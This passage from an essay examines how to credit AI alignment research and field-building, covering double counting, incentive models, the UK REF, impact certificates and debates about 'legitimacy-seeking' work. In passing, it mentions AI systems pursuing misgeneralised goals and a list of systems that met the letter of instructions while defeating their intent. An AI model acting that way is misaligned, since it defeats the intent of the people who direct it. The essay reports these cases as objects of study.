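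One commenter replied that multiplier effects are hard to achieve and easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift towards easier but useless problems. If so, q in the formula is close to zero. Another commenter thought the typical MATS participant had become worse at thinking about risks from AI. The author answered that the programme's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025, and that measures of technical ability had risen. Both could be right, since a programme can select better engineers who care less about the problem, so an "equal" recruit has to match the recruiter in judgment and motives as well as skill.

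A recruit's work can have negative value. One person in the discussion had helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020. The workshop participant whose plans changed most visibly left a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on making AI more capable.

### A worked estimate for a paper

None of these published estimates covers a paper, but the same method can be applied to one. Suppose 40 newcomers to the field cite a particular alignment paper in their first publications. Assume that 10% of them entered because of it, that half of those would otherwise have done equally useful safety work, and that each does five years of research with a relevance of 0.6. The paper's field-building effect is then

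40 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 5 × 0.6 = 6 QARYs

An evaluator could count the citations, but would probably have to guess the two percentages in the middle. Changing only those two gives:

| Came because of the paper | Left after displacement | Extra researchers | QARYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 75% | 9 | 27 |

The highest result is 45 times the lowest, and all three rows are believable. Newcomers often cite a famous paper because reviewers expect it, which would support the first row. If the paper opened up a subject that nobody had taken seriously before, the last row might be more accurate.

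The range is wide enough to change a decision. Suppose the paper took 3 QARYs of work that could have gone into another project. The recruits would add a fifth of that amount in the first case and nine times that amount in the last. If the evaluator considers all three cases equally likely, the average is 11.2 QARYs, nearly twice the middle estimate. Most of that average comes from the optimistic case, which a funder who sees only the average would not know.

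The calculation also treats everyone as an average scientist and leaves out discounting. At a discount rate of 20% a year, five years of research count as about 3.4, so the middle estimate falls from 6 QARYs to 4. If the newcomers need two years of training first, it falls to about 2.6. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about why people came. The evaluator could reduce that uncertainty fairly easily by asking the 40 people when they decided to enter the field and what they would have worked on without the paper. Their answers would be imperfect, but they might rule out the first or the last row.

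### Four ways to keep totals honest

Even a good estimate for one paper can mislead when added to others. The simplest precaution is to report direct and indirect value separately. The paper's entry might list two companies' use of its method as direct value, and the roughly 6 QARYs (range 0.6 to 27) of other people's research that it brought in as indirect value. Those people will report the same research as their own direct work, so only direct value should count toward the field's total. In the earlier chain of four people, this would count each person's work only once.

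Organisations can also agree to cap their combined claims on any one recruit at 100%. Suppose the claims for the paper, the programme and the foundation are 60%, 80% and 60% of the student's research. The total is 200%, so each claim is halved, to 30%, 40% and 30%. This is easier than calculating Shapley values, but it rewards whoever makes the largest claim. It also needs a correction for what the student would have done anyway. If there was a 50% chance that she would have joined the field without any of them, the combined claims should cover only half of her research.

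A cap or separate columns will work only if organisations know when they are claiming the same person. One commenter on Arb's report had taken part in AI Safety Camp, an online course and two rounds of MATS before receiving a grant for independent research, so at least four organisations could list this person as a success. With people's consent, programmes could compare their lists of alumni and divide the credit for each person. The Center for AI Safety avoided one such overlap by not counting workshop contributors again as attendees, but its models ignore interactions between programmes, so someone who went to both the workshop and the social could appear in both estimates. Comparing alumni lists would still leave out papers, which have no staff to claim credit for them. Programmes will divide a paper's share among themselves unless somebody claims it on the paper's behalf.

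The last option is to evaluate the field as a whole. In the student's case, this gives the earlier figure of $60,000 per year of research, without dividing the credit. Participants in the 2018 forum discussion about double counting proposed this for effective altruism, but said it was unclear whether to include the time that volunteers spend running local groups or talking to friends. They also pointed out that a funder can't tell from a total for the whole field which part to expand.

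## What happens when attracting attention is rewarded

The published estimates assume that people would do the same work whether or not anyone counted the results. This assumption is less likely to hold once money depends on the count. If a foundation awards grants according to how many newcomers cite a paper, researchers have a reason to write papers that newcomers will cite, even when a duller paper would do more for AI safety.

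### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the model, a worker divides time between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so for a fixed salary they will work those hours and divide them as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, an hour spent on it pays more than an hour spent on the other, so the worker moves all their time to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

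Suppose an alignment researcher works 40 hours a week, and the value of the work is

research hours × (10 + outreach hours)

Outreach makes the research more valuable but is worth nothing without it.

| Arrangement | Research hours | Outreach hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, best division of time | 25 | 15 | 625 |
| Fixed salary, research only | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Bonus for each new recruit | 0 | 40 | 0 |

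Real researchers care about their subject, and few would abandon it for a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for an extra hour of the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction comes from the worker's personal costs and equals the hours of unmeasured work lost for each hour added to the measured task. Suppose an hour of outreach is worth 3 and an hour of research is worth 5. If each extra hour of outreach displaces half an hour of research, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −2, and the funder should discourage outreach. If explaining the work to outsiders helps the researcher think, so that each extra hour of outreach adds 0.2 hours of research, the best bonus rises to 4. When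 the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero in every case.

The case for rewarding attention depends on whether seeking it helps or hinders the research. Dafoe's advice to aim for good research products rests on the assumption that seeking attention and doing good research usually go together. That seems right for a clear explanation of a real finding, but not for a paper that exaggerates its results.

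Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing tasks between workers, so that one does the tasks that are easy to measure and can earn a bonus, while another does the rest on a fixed salary. In alignment, a foundation could judge a training programme partly by its numbers while giving researchers several years of secure funding. This works only if the funding is secure, because a salary that a funder renews each year based on a researcher's reputation still rewards attracting attention.

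### Credit that draws people to the same problem

Rewards can also distort the choice of problem. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, studied how credit directs a scientific community's attention, and why some questions seem to receive too much of it. Three Stanford students restate the model in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018). Each researcher picks one project. Project j is worth wⱼ if anybody completes it, and researcher i has a probability pᵢⱼ of doing so. Everyone who succeeds on a project shares the credit equally, so a researcher's expected credit is

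wⱼ × pᵢⱼ × E[1 / (1 + K)]

where K is the number of other people who succeed on the same project and E means the expected value. This equal split is a form of the Shapley value.

Imagine two researchers and two problems. Either researcher is certain to solve the easy problem, which is worth 10. The hard problem is worth 40, but each has only a 10% chance of solving it.

| Choice | Expected credit | Expected total |
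|---|---|---|
| Both take the easy problem | 5 each | 10 |
| One takes each problem | 10 and 4 | 14 |
| Both take the hard problem | 3.8 each | 7.6 |

The expected total is highest when one person works on each problem. But whoever has the hard problem expects 4 and could get 5 by switching, so both end up on the easy one. Neither claims more than a fair share, but the second solution adds nothing. To persuade one of them to try the hard problem, the community would have to offer more than 50 for a solution worth 40. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), this is Kleinberg and Oren's main finding, that research communities may need to over-reward their key challenges to get anyone to solve them.

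Counterfactual credit gives better guidance here. When both researchers are on the easy problem, neither adds anything, and either would add 4 by moving.

The equal split limits the damage. As Carmon and colleagues report, Kleinberg and Oren proved that it never loses more than half of the best possible total. There is no such limit if everyone who succeeds gets full credit. For example, 50 researchers might choose among 50 projects, any of which each researcher is certain to complete. One project is worth 1.1 and the others are worth 1. With full credit for everyone, all 50 choose the first project, and the total is 1.1 instead of the possible 50.1. A funder who paid every organisation in full for every recruit it had helped would create the same incentive.

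Researchers' dislike of being beaten to a result can help, because it spreads them out. When Carmon and colleagues added this dislike to the model for equally able researchers, the best possible total was always less than 1.5 times the actual total.

Even so, researchers may crowd into a problem they would do better to leave alone. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) gives an example in which scientists race to decode an ancient inscription and only the winner is rewarded. Working on it requires an initial investment from each of them and takes time from their other research. By the paper's formula, a leading scholar working alone expects a net gain of 11. If a less able colleague joins, the colleague expects to gain 1, and the leader's expected gain falls to 6. Their combined expected gain is 4 lower than the leader's alone, but the solution should arrive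 a third sooner, which could be worth more than the loss if the problem is urgent.

Their paper also questions whether sharing partial results always speeds up science. If scientists can publish the easy stages separately, some will take the credit for those and stop before the hard stage. Alignment researchers often post early results online, so a topic can look busy while few people are working on its hardest part.

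These models leave out the value of checking. A second team that independently reaches the same answer adds nothing in the formula, but in a young field its result may be the only evidence that the first team was right.

### The Research Excellence Framework

Britain has run the largest experiment in paying universities for impact. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic assessment that guides the allocation of about £2 billion a year. Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski (2026), from the team that runs the REF, accept in their presentation *REF 2029 Town Hall* that it "inevitably drives behaviour" because money depends on it. The REF has covered impact since 2014. Under the official guidance (REF 2029, 2025), universities submit impact case studies, which describe how research benefited people outside academia. According to a briefing from Ulster University, panels judge the reach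 and significance of each case, and the impact part will count for 25% of the total score in the next round.

The rules do not require universities to divide the credit for an impact. Bournemouth University's *REF frequently asked questions* (2019) explains that in the 2021 round, every department that had made a "distinct and material" research contribution to an impact could submit its own case study of it, whether the departments were in the same university or different ones. Three departments that contributed to the same vaccine could therefore each present it to the assessors, just as the student's whole career can be claimed for the paper, for the programme and for the foundation.

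Because the REF guides the division of a fixed budget, these overlapping claims move money towards impacts that many departments can claim and away from those that only one can. The rule is practical because no one has to work out what share of the credit for a vaccine each department deserves, but it would be a bad way to calculate what British research had achieved as a whole.

The 2021 rules also included a safeguard that alignment funders could copy. The panels wanted to be satisfied that the research behind a case study was mostly of at least two-star quality, out of four, so a department could not earn money for weak research just because it had become famous.

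Documenting impact is expensive. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* (2015) reports an estimate by the research institute RAND Europe that this documentation cost universities £55 million in the first round. The entire previous assessment, in 2008, cost English institutions £47 million. The full 2021 exercise cost about £471 million, according to its evaluators at Technopolis. That was around £3 million per institution over seven years, or £6,000 per researcher submitted.

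An official report quoted in Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* puts these costs at 3% to 4% of the funding linked to the results, compared with an estimated 12% for grants that researchers compete for project by project. Most respondents to a survey of the research community thought the benefits outweighed the costs, according to *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* by UKRI, the national research funder. UKRI still decided to reduce the case study requirements. The same work would be a greater burden for a small alignment organisation, because tracing one influence through several companies takes a team of five about as long as it takes a university.

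None of these figures shows whether academics chose different research because of the REF. Two features of the REF suggest that the effect is moderate. Universities submitted about 7,000 case studies in 2021, roughly one for every eleven of the 76,000 staff whose work they submitted, so most academics did not need to produce one. In the next round, three quarters of the score will depend on things other than impact. An alignment researcher whose only funder judges grants by their visible influence faces a much stronger incentive than these academics do.

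### Paying for impact after the event

The REF rewards impact that has already happened. Some people in effective altruism have proposed doing this more directly through retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for a project after it has proved useful. In one version, the people doing the work issue an impact certificate, which gives its buyer the right to claim credit for the work. Investors can buy the certificate early, which pays for the project, and sell it to a funder later if the work succeeds.

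Paying for finished work is appealing because it is often easier to judge than a proposal. Certificates would also prevent the usual kind of double counting. If the paper, the programme and the foundation issued one certificate for the student's career, they would have to agree on how to divide it, and their shares would add up to 100%. The negotiation might be difficult, but at least it would happen before they reported their results. However, paying for finished work can't change what happened, so it affects research only if other people expect similar payments in future.

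Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, tried the idea in 2015 with Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. They bought certificates for a few finished projects, mostly from people in effective altruism. Their trial showed that such sales were possible, but it was far too small to test whether the prospect of a sale changes what people work on. No trial in AI safety seems to have been large enough to do so either.

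Because a certificate's price can't fall below zero, an investor can profit from funding a project that does harm on average. Suppose a group plans a dramatic public demonstration of a dangerous AI system. There is an even chance that it will bring the field benefits worth $100,000 or prove misleading and do $200,000 of damage. On average, it does $50,000 of harm. But the certificate will be worth $100,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, so an investor can pay $30,000 for it and still expect to make $20,000.

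A funder could cap payment at a project's expected value before it began, which in this example is zero. This would remove the incentive, but the funder would have to estimate what people could have known at the time. That is almost as hard as judging a proposal, which retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

Field-building effects often take several years to appear. A retroactive funder who waited that long would leave investors or researchers to cover the costs in the meantime. A funder who paid sooner would have to rely on early signs such as downloads, press coverage and applications to training programmes, which measure attention.

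### How much alignment research aims at legitimacy

Some people in the field think attention has already become a goal in itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, made this complaint in early 2023 while explaining why his team was closing an office for alignment researchers in Berkeley. He wrote that many people who said they did alignment research were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". He thought many good people noticed this and felt somewhat deceived. He also thought it led researchers to argue about the side effects of work when they should have been asking whether it was true and useful.

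In the discussion, another participant guessed that 10% to 20% of the field fell into this group. Habryka put the share at about 70% of funding and full-time staff, and included all of DeepMind's alignment work. Rohin Shah, who worked there, replied that this was "pretty wild". He agreed that some of the work, especially his own, had that purpose, and defended it as a good thing to do. But he estimated that it took up about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams, or 20% during one project.

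That project collected examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to pursue the wrong thing in a new situation. Shah regarded naming and describing the problem as progress on alignment. But most of that work was finished before the team began collecting examples, which were mainly meant to convince other people.

The estimates look contradictory, but they describe different things:

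| Estimate | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Habryka | People and money in the whole field, by main motive |
| 10–20% | Another participant | People in the whole field |
| 10% | Shah | Effort on two DeepMind teams at the time |
| 20% | Shah | The same teams during the goal misgeneralisation project |
| 10–50% | Shah | Motivation on those teams, if anyone could measure it |

Habryka explained that he meant the balance of motives, not the balance of work. A researcher might spend every day on experiments but be motivated mainly by the hope that the results will persuade colleagues to take the risks seriously. Once Shah considered motives, his range rose to 10–50%, which narrowed the gap a good deal.

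They also had different groups of people in mind. Habryka counted people whose doctorates he had helped fund, and he thought many of them wanted the degree in order to be taken seriously. He also discussed the Anthropic staff who make models more capable, and suggested that a large part of their purpose was to earn the company influence. Someone who counted only people publishing alignment research would leave out most of both groups. One participant guessed that this difference might explain 10% to 30% of the disagreement about the field as a whole.

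Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Habryka remembered Shah saying that nearly all the work he and his colleagues did was about convincing others. Shah thought he had probably been talking about his collaborators on the goal misgeneralisation project, and Habryka accepted this as the most likely explanation.

A disagreement remained about whether the research was any good. Shah suspected that Habryka considered most of DeepMind's experimental projects "basically useless". Anyone who believes a project can't help directly will naturally look for another reason people are doing it. A survey of the researchers' motives would not settle the disagreement, because they could sincerely be trying to make progress and still be failing.

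Another participant pointed out that "seeming legit" could mean explaining to colleagues why alignment matters, or seeking high status for the field so that researchers' own careers are safe and they can feel important. Habryka included the first in his 70% and called it reasonable in itself. He objected to most of the field doing it at once, and thought people could easily slip from the first aim into the second. Someone else agreed that each of these efforts had a good idea behind it, but said they had backfired to the extent that people avoided the most uncomfortable claims about AI to look respectable.

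The 70% figure is one person's impression, and no one has checked it against a list of projects. But the worry behind it doesn't depend on the exact number. A field can still work well if some researchers mainly explain its problems to others, but if most of them do, newcomers will find few people working on the problems that attracted them.

### Problems that leaders can already see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) makes a more radical argument, applying the word "legible" to problems instead of pieces of work. A problem is legible if company leaders and officials understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system until it is solved. Leaders may release a system without noticing problems that are obscure, hard to understand or easy to overlook.

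Dai argues that work on visible problems has low or even negative value. If these problems are holding up a release, solving them brings it forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Suppose companies need four years to fix the visible problems and researchers need seven to fix a hidden one. Companies will then use systems with the hidden flaw for three years. If extra researchers fix the visible problems in two years, that period grows to five. If somebody instead convinces the companies that the hidden problem is real, they wait until year seven and never use systems with the flaw. Dai therefore thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

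This matters for field building because newcomers tend to choose problems whose importance they can already see. On Dai's view, if an alignment result attracts 50 people to a well-known problem, each added person may do harm. A result that reveals an overlooked problem, however, could be among the most valuable. A team may also need to change subject once it has made a problem visible, which is difficult if it has just hired people to work on that problem.

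The most common objection was that leaders do not wait for visible problems to be fixed. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If companies release their systems in year three regardless, fixing the visible problems by year two removes a danger without making the release any earlier. Dai answered a similar objection by restating the argument to cover only problems that would delay a release, which keeps its logic sound but makes it apply to fewer problems.

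Another commenter thought many well-known problems would never delay a release, and gave the example of the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Anthropic would be unlikely to wait for a better version, so if a talented philosopher declined to work on it, powerful AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse document. The commenter also argued that problems often become easier to solve when they become visible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments, so researchers who left a problem at that point would be leaving just when progress was possible.

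Some readers distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should not do something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody releases it unsafely. One commenter thought the two cases differed because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing.

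Dai anticipated an objection based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one. Dai questioned how strong that dependence was, and suggested looking for problems even less visible than the one Christiano was aiming at.

There is also a risk of encouraging useless work. Most problems that nobody understands are not important, and some have been neglected for good reason. Readers repeatedly asked for examples. Dai gave few at first, because people who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it, but later published a list. Funders have the same difficulty, since someone making progress on a hidden problem can look much like someone making none.

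It is easier to argue that work on visible problems can have low value than that it does harm. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that embarrass them, so an outside researcher who helps may only save them some time. The work does harm only if the visible problem is delaying a release and a more dangerous problem would remain once it is fixed. Both conditions may hold for a few problems, but an evaluator should have evidence of them before subtracting anything from a paper's impact.

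### Credit for holding back

Someone who decides not to publish a dangerous idea produces nothing for anyone to see. In a 2026 comment on Ngo's post about how alignment research had sped up AI, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described such a decision. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to get more out of existing language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It decided not to write up these ideas and continued its theoretical research.

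The commenter argued that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". If the group had developed its ideas, it would probably have grown and its members would have become better known and richer. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026, when its funding improved. The commenter made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Ngo had praised for integrity. Someone with even better judgment might have refused to join OpenAI, and nobody would have heard of them.

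Counterfactual impact can in principle include restraint, but restraint is hard to prove. As one person replied, anyone can claim credit for things they didn't do. Another suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of an idea, which reveals nothing but lets them prove later that they had it. However, showing that the idea was good, and not just a vague hunch, may take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, and few people would do that work for an idea they never intend to use.

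Holding back may also achieve little if others have the same idea. Researchers at Google had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning, so the Prague group's silence about this probably didn't delay anyone for long. Withholding an idea further from what others were doing would deserve more credit, but it would be harder to show that few others had it.

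Ngo replied that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small because some people won't make the sacrifice. That could work in a group whose members know one another well enough to notice who turned down a job, but a foundation reading applications from strangers wouldn't know. One participant therefore proposed the reverse, penalizing people for visible harm, as a pollution tax penalizes factories. This is more practical because harmful work leaves a record. It would also reduce the advantage of people who publish everything, without anyone having to verify what others kept to themselves.

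A funder can also take the simpler step of asking applicants what they decided not to pursue and why, though the answers would be hard to check. Grants that last several years at least ensure that one quiet year doesn't end a career.

### The cost of ignoring attention

Funders would also be mistaken to respond to these problems by ignoring field-building effects and paying only for new findings. In the example of the researcher with 40 hours a week, spending every hour on research produced a value of 400, while the best division of time produced 625. A field that gave no credit for explanation would lose more than a third of the possible value.

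Work that explains a known problem well would lose the most if funders counted only new findings. Suppose a researcher spends a year assembling clear examples of goal misgeneralisation and discovers nothing new. Forty engineers at an AI company read them, and each then spends an extra 5% of their time on the problem for two years, which adds up to four years of work. Those funders would give the project no credit. The gain depends on what the engineers would otherwise have been doing, but it could easily exceed the year the project took.

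The field's critics value some of this work. Habryka liked the effects of a public list of cases in which AI systems had followed their instructions literally but defeated the intent behind them, although he thought the list was meant to make alignment look legitimate. Dai's argument also supports such work, provided it shows decision makers a danger they had overlooked.

Explanation is also easier to evaluate than people often assume, if the evaluator measures understanding instead of popularity. In the 2022 pilot study, machine learning researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with various introductions to AI risk. A funder could instead give a new explanation to a random half of a group of engineers, then ask everyone to describe the problem, say when it would matter and give the best objection to it. An exaggerated explanation might attract more readers, but it would not help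 them answer those questions correctly.
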